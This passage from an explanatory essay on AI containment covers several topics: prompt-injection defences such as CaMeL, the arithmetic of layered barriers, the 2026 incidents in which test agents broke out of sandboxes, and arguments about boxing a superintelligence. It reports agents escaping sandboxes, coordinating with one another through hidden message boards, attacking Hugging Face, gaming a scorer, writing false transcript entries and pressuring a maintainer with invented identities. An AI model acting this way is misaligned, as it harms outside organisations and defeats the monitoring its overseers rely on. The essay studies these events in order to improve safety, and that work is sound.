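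CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti, Tramèr and others presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), relies on the structure of the agent instead. It uses two models. A privileged model plans the work but never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Willison explains the process with a user who asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

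1. The privileged model reads the user's request, and nothing else, and writes a short program: fetch the email, extract Bob's address, send the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address.
4. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted, because it came from the email.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a security policy. If the address is one the user already trusts, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the user has to approve it.

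Hostile text in the email can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model finished writing the program before anyone opened the email. Debenedetti and colleagues noticed that in the two-model design Willison proposed in 2023, a hostile email could still change the address so that the reminder went to the wrong person. The labels address this weakness by letting the interpreter treat every value that depends on the email as untrusted.

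CaMeL relies quite heavily on the privileged model behaving well, though it doesn't rely on the quarantined model to do so. If the privileged model had harmful aims, it could write a program to pursue them, and only the security policies could stop it. CaMeL also assumes that the user's request is honest. It protects users from outsiders, which is only part of what the designer of a high-risk system needs from containment.

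### What the separation costs

The usual test is AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks, in settings such as email and banking, and 629 attempted attacks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives an early figure of 67% of tasks completed with the CaMeL defence. Debenedetti and colleagues later reported 77%, compared with 84% for an agent without it.

*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that CaMeL completed far fewer ordinary tasks, only 29 of 97 (30%), while the rival completed 59. None of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but a few succeeded against the rival. The rival's developers ran the test and had to adapt CaMeL's code for it, so the result may understate what CaMeL can do. The gap between 30% and 77% suggests that how much CaMeL reduces task completion depends heavily on the model and on how well engineers fit the defence to it.

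By the rule of three, zero successes in 629 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 1 in 200, even if future attacks resemble those in the benchmark. The argument from CaMeL's structure is stronger evidence because it also covers attacks nobody has thought of yet.

Some tasks don't fit the structure. If a user asks an agent to do whatever an email says, the necessary steps are in the untrusted text, so the privileged model can't plan them in advance. Running two models also uses more text. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that for the median task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output text as an agent without a defence. This overhead seems to be falling in newer designs. *Kairos* (2026), which describes a defence that checks an agent's actions at the boundary of the system, reports about 18% more text in ordinary use and 34%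 more under attack.

Users also have to write the security policies and keep them up to date. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledged that prompt injection was not fully solved, partly because people who face constant requests for approval start agreeing to everything. Tallam and Miller add that CaMeL doesn't block indirect signals such as the timing of an agent's actions, the kind of covert channel that Lampson described in 1973.

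*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), one of several extensions of CaMeL, checks the whole program before any of it runs. Suppose a company requires an agent to get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when the program reached that step, perhaps after hours of work. CaMeLoT first converts the program into a map of every path it could take, and a standard verification tool searches the map for a path that breaks the rule. If the tool finds one, the privileged model gets that path as feedback and tries again. Because the map simplifies loops, the tool sometimes rejects a safe program.

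*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to prepare for whatever might appear there. Its programs contained about 40 branches on average, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo tasks. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance that leading models achieve without the restriction. Hostile content could no longer add actions to the plan, but false information on the screen could still make the agent follow the wrong branch.

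In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) showed that an attack can still succeed against a group of agents that delegate work to one another, even when each agent has its own CaMeL protection. Text that one agent treats as untrusted can reach the next as part of a trusted request. They proved that, under mild assumptions, any such group with a source of untrusted data has this weakness. They propose sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels.

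In the benchmark, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. The 0.2% is an average over a fixed set of attacks, so it doesn't measure how often an attacker who knew about the gap and aimed for it would succeed. The separate channels reduced the number of tasks the agents completed, though only modestly for the strongest models.

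### The arithmetic of layers

Any single barrier may have a gap, so designers usually combine several, an approach called defence in depth. Suppose a harmful action has to pass three barriers and each fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million attempts (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01).

Now suppose that one failure in ten has a cause that defeats every barrier at once, such as a flaw in the operating system they all run on. Each barrier still fails once in 100 attempts, but the probability of a shared failure is 0.1 × 0.01, or one in 1,000. The probability that all three barriers fail independently is 0.009³, which is less than one in a million. The total is about one in 1,000, a thousand times worse than the first estimate. Reliability engineers call this calculation the beta-factor model, where beta is the shared fraction of failures.

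| Number of barriers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | About 1 in 1,000 |

If the barriers share a tenth of their failures, the third barrier adds little and the fourth almost nothing. Cutting the shared fraction to a hundredth would reduce the risk far more, to about one in 10,000. To get close to one in a million, the designer would need a shared fraction of about one in 10,000.

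Real barriers tend to fail together. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of the same program, and ran each version on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, apparently because some cases were hard for everyone. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the same of AI systems that perceive the world, and say there is no feasible way to prove that two of them fail independently. They call multiplying failure rates simplistic, but still think varied barriers are usually better than one.

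Shared causes of failure can be easy to miss. The research group might protect its simulations with file permissions, a second model that reviews the agent's changes, and a scientist who approves them. If the scientist reads only the second model's summary, a change that fools the model will probably get past the scientist too, leaving the group with two barriers instead of three. The calculation also assumes that failures happen by chance, but a capable agent looking for a way out will target whatever the barriers have in common.

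### Ten principles for agents

An international conference on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 led to a list of ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. Its drafters looked for practices that developers, governments and standards bodies had already arrived at separately.

| Principle | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Least privilege | Permissions that fit the current task and change with it |
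| Traceable identity | A way to tell which agent acted, and on whose authority |
| Auditability | Records that let people reconstruct what the agent did |
| Validated deployment | Tests and release criteria suited to the agent's autonomy and setting |
| Adversarial resilience | The ability to withstand, detect and recover from attacks |
| Multi-agent stability | Protection against failures that arise between agents |
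| Runtime assurance | Continuing checks that the agent has not drifted from what testers approved |
| Interruptibility | Ways to pause, redirect, stop and reverse the agent that it cannot tamper with |
| Legibility | Explanations of the agent's decisions that people can understand |
| Human oversight | Human decisions at set points, depending on the risk and how reversible the action is |

Most principles on the list are closer to containment-first than to trust-first thinking. Validated deployment is the main exception, since it requires evidence about the agent before release. Human oversight combines the two approaches, because people can relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable.

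Experts agree most strongly on least privilege. Official guidance in Singapore, China and the United States supports it, although it is not yet an enforceable rule for agents. There is much less agreement on multi-agent stability, which fits what Peters-Gill and colleagues found. Expert agreement that a practice is sensible is weak evidence that it works against a very capable agent.

The list also omits agents that work exactly as their engineers built them but pursue harmful goals. It covers only agents that malfunction, that people misuse or that attackers take over. Some of the principles would still help, especially a stop mechanism that the agent can't tamper with. But the containment-first view starts from the possibility of agents with harmful goals, which the conference left for future work.

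### Has the trust only moved?

O'Neill's point that guarantees ultimately rest on trust applies to all these designs. CaMeL's users, for example, have to trust the interpreter, its developers and whoever wrote the security policies. A sceptic could object that the trust has only moved, and that careless builders would leave the system no safer than before.

The objection is right that trust has moved, but people can have much better grounds for trusting a guard than a large model. The warehouse monitor applies one formula. An engineer can read it, test it at the boundary and prove that it never allows a command that breaks the rule. The monitor can also stay the same while developers replace the AI it guards, so it can build up a longer operating record than a frequently retrained model. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that when engineers have good reason to think a guard may contain no faults,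 they can make very strong claims about the whole system.

Such proofs are possible for programs much larger than one formula. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires. A large model has billions of weights and no specification of that kind to check them against. For agents, *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves that, in a small programming language that can express designs like CaMeL, changing data labeled untrusted cannot change any value that the system accepts as trusted. This holds however the model responds to the text it reads.

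However, a proof covers only what is in its specification. If a user marks the wrong address as trusted, even a flawless interpreter will send the file there. The agents that Peters-Gill and colleagues studied each had the protection that CaMeL is meant to provide, but the weakness was in the connection between them, which no single agent's guarantee covered. Someone still has to choose the right property to prove and the boundary within which it must hold.

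The reply also depends on the guard being simple, so it works best when the guard checks something like a position, a spending limit or a data label. If the guard has to determine whether a diagnosis is honest or whether code is malicious, it will probably need a large model of its own, which its builders will understand little better than the model it guards.

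## What happened when AI developers relied on containment in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people or computers during tests of hacking ability. To measure the models' full abilities, all three had tested them without some of the safeguards in the versions customers use, so the test environment was the main protection for outsiders. OpenAI's agents broke through barriers, Anthropic's found an internet connection that nobody knew was open, and AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access.

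### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text, called the flag. Every agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet connection, and had no permitted way to contact the other agents. But the sandboxes shared some internal services. In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI traced the problem back to training runs in the spring.

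| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 May | Left a first message for other agents | No known response |
| 26 May | Reached the open internet | An internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access at about this time |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of a shared service | Investigated an alert and traced it to an ExploitGym run, but advised that the run need not stop |
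| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Found the compromise, took the service offline and rebuilt it |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Restarted the cybersecurity evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 16–17 July | Went on probing OpenAI's own network | Asked Hugging Face, which had just disclosed an attack, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
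| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | Responded to a new alert, stopped the evaluations and told Hugging Face of the connection |

The break-in at Hugging Face came about six and a half weeks after the sighting in late May and two weeks after the alert of 27 June. The people who responded to the alert knew that agents were using a message board, but OpenAI says the leaders who handled the outage a week later did not know about the board or what it meant. They repaired the flaw they had found, reported it to the software's maker and restarted the evaluations. The agents were back on the internet within about a day.

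At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on dozens of servers, took full control of at least one machine, and copied four private code repositories along with some internal data and login credentials. DeBardeleben notes that Hugging Face later reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions, or about four a minute if they were spread over three days. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents also got into four other services, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

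The barrier between the agents and the internet relied on the same service as the barrier between one agent and another, so a weakness in that service undermined both. Multiplying the failure rates of separate barriers is misleading because they can fail together in this way. OpenAI now wants several independent controls for each security objective.

OpenAI's response on 19 and 20 July included closing 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and deleting 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. Staff reported that all work with the main model's family was shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July they found one more version still running. Shutting down a research model evidently requires a good record of where its copies are.

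OpenAI already had programs that read models' chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these evaluations. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made this estimate in hindsight, and an alert would have helped only if the people receiving it had stopped the run, which they did not do on 27 June.

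### What outside investigators found

Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Around 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent became a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the rest came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

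OpenAI's technical report describes agents that cheated by looking for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would reject a flag obtained by cheating, so they looked for ways to make their cheating appear legitimate.

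The agents attacked a company to get around a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer did not contain, and OpenAI confirms that their scores did not improve. The disagreement over their motive matters for prevention, because hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents that already had them and were trying to get around a scoring check.

The two accounts also differ on tampering. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors read. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained false entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but had run another. The statements may refer to different records. All the false entries looked like small trials, and the investigators saw no agent succeed in rewriting the original transcripts afterwards. Even so, a developer that relies on transcripts for monitoring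 also has to protect them from the agents.

OpenAI limited the inquiry to the agents' behaviour from late June to 13 July, excluding the effectiveness of the safeguards, the earlier training runs and the company's own handling of the warnings. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, but the investigators say they marked every cut that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting choices, but they stand by their findings.

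The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to use AI agents for much of the reading, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that one of the models under investigation had helped to analyse the evidence, and that this method would fail badly if the models were really conspiring. Another commenter agreed that the limits were surprising, but pointed out that OpenAI had invited the investigators back twice when their first access was inadequate.

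### The AI Security Institute's July test

AISI's sandbox separated the agents from the institute's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of it. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they would have the same resources as a human attacker.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge, using seven models and two simulated networks. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took no such actions, but they had an average of fewer than nine runs each, which is too few to show that they are safer.

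In the most serious run, Mythos 5 used several invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages and files to other people and left public notes that later agents found and used. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but says that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided, that avoiding it depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

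On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff ended every run and isolated the machines within about an hour of the discovery. The response was fast, but the agents' activity had begun three days earlier, on 25 July, and nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran.

Some conditions made misbehaviour more likely. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. Nobody had told the agents what they must not do on the internet. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI's technical report lists this as one of five possible factors. Faulty prompts explain only part of the misbehaviour, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

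GitHub, where much of this happened, confirmed that some of the actions broke its terms. It also helped AISI remove what the agents had left behind. This suggests the events were not invented, though Pinsent Masons also reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt.

AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access in any evaluation, and is adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action in progress. It also checks that tasks can be solved in the intended way.

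### Anthropic's disclosures

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude, Anthropic's family of models, could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model broke into a real organisation's systems. The prompts had said that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company.

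| Model | Harm | Response to signs that the target was real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | Took credentials and reached several hundred rows of a company's data | Recognised the system as real and continued |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used a security company's credentials | Decided that it was still in a simulation |
| An internal research model | Compromised one company's application | Stopped |

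Only the newest of the three models stopped, which is encouraging, but Anthropic warns against concluding much from three different situations. That model had also scanned about 9,000 targets before it attacked the company.

The earliest of these break-ins happened in April, and Anthropic found them on 23 and 24 July. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the first day of the review and informed the testing company and the victims on 27 July. The two victims it reached had not noticed the break-ins. A later, much larger review of 481 million transcripts found four incidents, all in evaluations built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

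In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been misinformed about their surroundings. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it also blamed the models' motivated reasoning, which AISI's researchers saw in Mythos 5 too, and their recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

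### New barriers and their costs

OpenAI has rebuilt much of its research environment on the assumption that any one part may fail. High-risk code must now run in a stronger type of sandbox, with separate network controls at the sandbox and around the whole cluster of computers. OpenAI says these workloads can no longer reach the internet directly or through another system. They get any web content they need from a service that stores copies. Other research work may fetch live pages only with case-by-case approval. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in October the company also said it would end internet access during the training of frontier models.

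OpenAI has not completely sealed off its research computers, because some of the work depends on outside material. Agents that write software need to install packages, and some tasks require them to consult web pages. Before the incident, OpenAI had weighed this usefulness against the threat as it then understood it, and had left connections that its models were able to exploit. A store of copied pages can supply the material without a live connection to the outside, but someone still has to build, update and secure it.

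The new barriers also had gaps. Green (2026) reports in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that an OpenAI agent again reached an outside system in September, and that the company paused further reinforcement learning on its latest internal model. Anthropic searched its recent internal evaluations and found several misconfigured sandboxes that models had exploited, though none of these cases had led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

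Containment on this scale takes a lot of time and compute. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and also held back its largest planned run. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored, though the figure varies a good deal between workloads. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators, which use more compute. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

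Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for manual review at the end of August. It also built a classifier that blocks an agent's action, ends the task and alerts a person when the agent probes its surroundings too aggressively or unexpectedly gains internet access. Before an evaluation, outside testers must now try to break their own sandboxes, confirm that the tasks are solvable, and give the model explicit limits. Prompts should tell the model not to use the internet, because earlier prompts only said, incorrectly, that it had no internet access.

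In April, before anyone had found these incidents, Anthropic began a company-wide security effort and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It acknowledges that the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where the break-ins happened.

### How often the barriers held

Nobody has published a success rate for containment. METR has collected 44 cases in which major developers' agents went against what their users wanted, escaped from tests or fabricated results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These cases show that the Hugging Face attack was not a freak event, but judging how well the barriers worked would also require the number of attempts that failed.

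The available rates are hard to compare. AISI found serious unsanctioned actions outside the test in about 8% of its runs of one difficult challenge with open internet access. Anthropic found break-ins at real organisations in about 1 run in 23,500, across many different kinds of evaluations. In most of Anthropic's runs, the model may never have looked for a connection, and such runs don't test whether a barrier would have held.

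The tests were also unusually provocative because they rewarded persistence in hacking, gave some agents far more time to reason than any customer's agent would get, and left out protections that customers' versions have. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that adding its products' instructions and surrounding software cut the models' tendency to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym by more than a factor of 100. The rates are therefore weak evidence about ordinary use, but they matter for the safety of testing, because developers run such tests routinely and the people harmed had no part in them.

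Almost everything known about these cases comes from the organisations responsible for them, and they can report only what they detect. Anthropic checked for incidents because a competitor had disclosed an attack, and found break-ins that two of the victims had missed. The cryptographer Matthew Green suspects that there are many more cases, because outside researchers keep finding traces of agent activity on public websites. He also mentions an incident involving Google's Gemini. The record probably undercounts failures, but it also leaves out successes, because a developer has little reason to announce that an agent tried a barrier and gave up.

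### Environments, models or institutions

Some of the evidence points to badly built test environments. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some of these were probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Anthropic's prompts gave the models false information about the internet, and some of AISI's prompts made an honest solution look impossible. On this reading, developers should repair the tasks, describe the test environment truthfully and close the connections.

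Agents in the same situation behaved differently, which a bad environment doesn't explain. Some agents that found OpenAI's message board left, and one described the activity there as "clearly unethical". Another paused because it had no authority to attack Hugging Face, but carried on after a second agent posted "GO". All four Opus 4.7 runs continued after the model recognised that its target was real. These facts favour the view that the models should have been better aligned. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect similar incidents as agents become more capable, even with better security controls.

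The two explanations overlap, because flawed environments can also shape a model during training. OpenAI found that during one of the training runs behind the main model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them, and some were rewarded for it. Anthropic tested the connection directly by training a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. None of the production models Anthropic tested in the same simulations misbehaved to the same degree. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding cheating can cause this behaviour, but Anthropic does not claim that it was the only cause of the real incidents.

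DeBardeleben rejects the idea that the model "went rogue". The agents were still pursuing the objective that OpenAI had given them after the environment had failed to contain them, so for him the important question is how success on a benchmark came to carry real power over other people's systems. That puts the emphasis on the institution, which chose the task, reduced the safeguards and relied on the barrier. (Who should answer for the harm is a separate matter.)

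Green is harsher about OpenAI's conduct. He points out that its staff saw an agent posting messages in May and did nothing, and acted in July only because the agents' traffic had crashed a server. Even then, he says, they applied a "band-aid" and left a publicly known flaw unrepaired. He treats the adequacy of sandboxing as an open question and mainly weighs other people's arguments about it. His criticism supports the narrower point that a sandbox is of limited use if its operators don't act when it leaks. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

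AISI had warnings too. On 21 July, the day OpenAI went public, it published a finding that models had cheated in all of its cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic stopped its own evaluations two days later. AISI's agents still had open internet access on 25 July, when they began to act against real people. AISI has since said it was too slow to reconsider whether such access was still an acceptable risk.

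The case against the institution is the strongest of the three readings of the Hugging Face attack because it rests on dated alerts and decisions, while the other two depend partly on interpreting the models' reasoning. If staff had stopped the runs in May or June, the impossible tasks and the models' recklessness would probably not have harmed Hugging Face in July. In the case of Anthropic's break-ins, nobody at the company is known to have ignored an alert, and the open connection and the models' behaviour explain more of what happened.

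OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts addresses the failure of 27 June, when the run was allowed to continue unless somebody decided to stop it. Responders are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

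## Can a system more capable than its designers be contained?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were skilled hackers, but OpenAI's staff eventually found them, read their messages and shut them down. Developers might not get that chance with a more capable system. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word "superintelligence" for an AI that outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. Nobody has built one yet, so the debate over whether anyone could contain one relies on logic, mathematics and comparisons with weaker systems.

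### Useful or contained

The best-known argument against containment is a dilemma:

1. A system is useful only if it can affect the world through some channel, even if the channel is just text on a screen.
2. A sufficiently capable system can exploit any such channel, including the people who read its output.
3. So a sufficiently capable system is either useless or uncontained.

David Chalmers defended the first premise in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He considered running AI systems in a simulated world that no information could enter or leave. He concluded that a perfectly leakproof world would be pointless, because people would at least have to look at it to benefit from it, and looking would let the systems inside affect them. He also worried about information going in, since a system that understood human psychology might persuade people to release it.

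The second premise is older. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. In a year, the jailers would do only about as much thinking as the prisoner does in 32 seconds. Vinge had little doubt that within a few years the prisoner would come up with helpful advice that would also set the prisoner free.

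*Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, examined the most promising kind of boxed system, an "oracle" AI that acts only by answering questions. The paper considered precautions such as resetting the oracle after every question so that it can't carry a plan from one answer to the next. It concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom suggested building several slightly different oracles and showing people an answer only when all the oracles agree. This could expose one oracle's private agenda, but it would fail if the oracles shared a fault or coordinated.

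### How wide the channel has to be

The first premise is true, but "some channel" covers everything from a single yes or no to full control of a computer.

| Permitted output | Possible use | Remaining danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes or no | Choosing between two designs | A wrong answer to an important question |
| A number within set limits | Adjusting a drug dose | A bad number inside the limits |
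| A formal proof that a small program checks | Mathematics and verified software | A flaw in the checker or a badly stated theorem |
| A page of advice | Medicine, research or policy | Persuasion, and errors that readers can't spot |
| Control of software tools | Most computer work | Direct action |

Suppose mathematicians isolate a system and let it output only formal proofs. A small program checks every step and shows them one word, "valid" or "invalid". The system might be hostile and far better at mathematics than they are, but if the checker works, they can believe the theorem. This is possible because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The method would not work for advice on how to run an economy, which has no comparable check.

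Narrow systems can also be valuable outside mathematics. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) reports that a diagnostic system from Microsoft AI, the division Suleyman leads, solved 85% of a set of very hard published medical cases, compared with about 20% for the best human doctors. The doctors had to work without colleagues or reference books, so the comparison overstates the system's advantage. Still, a doctor can use such a diagnosis without giving the system control of anything.

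The word "any" makes the second premise too strong. Intelligence helps a system find gaps in a barrier but doesn't create gaps where there are none. A system limited to a hundred yes-or-no answers can send only 100 bits, about as much as 12 characters of ordinary text, which leaves little room for persuasion. But a narrow channel does less to limit the harm from a false answer. If officials ask whether a new vaccine is safe for millions of people, one false answer could be disastrous. The channel may also be wider than its designers think, because of the covert channels that Lampson described.

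There is some evidence about how well the people dealing with a contained system would resist persuasion. From 2002, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played a boxed AI in text conversations with volunteers whose task was to keep him in. He reported persuading three of the five to release him. Five games are very few, and he never published the transcripts, but he had only ordinary human abilities. By contrast, the software maintainer whom Mythos 5 pressured in July 2026 refused. A superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive than either, though nobody knows how much more persuasive it is possible to be.

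The dilemma between usefulness and containment is better described as a trade-off than as a universal law. Each time developers widen a system's channel to the outside world, it becomes more useful and harder to contain. The argument that the two conflict is strong for agents that give open-ended advice and use tools, which earn developers the most.

### The computability argument

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that perfect containment would require a computer program that cannot exist. This argument does not involve persuasion. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the final version of the paper in 2021.

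The argument starts from the halting problem, which asks whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. The answer is clear for some programs but hard to determine for others. For instance, a program that searches for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture stops only if there is one.

Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed in 1936 that no program can answer the halting question correctly in every case. Suppose a perfect tester existed. A programmer could then write a program that runs the tester on its own code and does the opposite of what the tester predicts, running forever if the tester predicts it will stop and stopping if the tester predicts it will run forever. The tester would be wrong about this program, so a perfect tester cannot exist.

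Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect test for harmful programs would solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose *Harm(R, D)* is a program that always finishes and correctly reports whether program *R*, run on input *D*, will harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Write a new program, *HaltHarm*, which first runs *T* on *I* and then, if *T* stops, does something that harms people.
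3. *T* runs in isolation, so it can't harm anyone by itself. *HaltHarm* therefore harms people exactly when *T* stops.
4. Apply *Harm* to *HaltHarm*. Its answer reveals whether *T* stops on *I*.
5. This works for every *T* and *I*, so *Harm* would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so *Harm* cannot exist.

To apply this theorem to superintelligence, they call a machine "containable" if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever it would do harm and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy would need to use *Harm*. They also assume that a superintelligence could run any program on any input, and that at least one of its available operations harms people.

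### What the proof leaves open

The proof is valid, but its definition of containment is unusually demanding. It requires a test that classifies every program correctly, whereas a container is safe as long as it never approves a harmful program, even if it also rejects many safe ones. Suppose a gate rejects any program without a proof of harmlessness. It would reject *HaltHarm* for lack of such a proof, without determining whether *T* stops. If *T* runs forever, the gate has rejected a harmless program, which loses some usefulness but hurts nobody.

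A container can also restrict a system's actions without predicting its behaviour. The theorem assumes that the machine can perform the harmful operation, but a designer may be able to remove that ability. A system that can only display a number from 1 to 10 can't open a valve, whatever it computes, although a person who reads the number might open one.

The proof does not depend on a system's intelligence. It also applies to ordinary software, so no program can perfectly screen smartphone apps for harm. Phone makers still limit what apps can do by denying them access to one another's files.

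An example in the paper shows how much people can learn about particular programs despite such theorems. Among all programs of a given size that eventually stop, the "busy beaver" is the one that writes the most symbols. No general method can identify busy beavers. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, nobody had been able to prove whether about 40 programs of one small size (five internal states) ever stopped. In 2024 an online group, most of them amateurs, settled the remaining cases with a computer-checked proof. They confirmed that the record holder, which was discovered in 1989 and stops after 47,176,870 steps, is the busy beaver for that size.

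Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. But they argue that a superintelligence could help with epidemics, poverty or climate change only if it had powerful sensors, a general programming language and the state of the world as its input, and that no available verification method could handle such a system. They may be right, but this claim about what makes a system useful repeats the first premise of the dilemma, and the mathematics does not establish it.

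Even Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks people won't be able to control advanced AI, notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the proof covers only arbitrary programs. He also quotes a statement that researchers generally seem to think confinement can't last, but their opinion is weaker evidence than a proof.

The theorem rules out a universal filter that stops every harmful program and lets every safe one through. In practice, designers would first need a definition of "harm" precise enough for a computer to test, which nobody can provide. Alfonseca and colleagues assume such a definition for the sake of argument.

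### An agent with nothing to gain outside

Another approach is to remove the system's reason for escaping. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter designed an agent for this purpose called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator.

The work happens in episodes. The door locks when an episode begins. At each step the agent outputs some text, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. When the episode is over, the operator can leave with the results. Leaving early also ends the episode. If an episode has *m* steps, the agent chooses its outputs to maximise the expected value of

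*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₘ

where *r*₁ is the reward at the first step and so on. Rewards in later episodes count for nothing.

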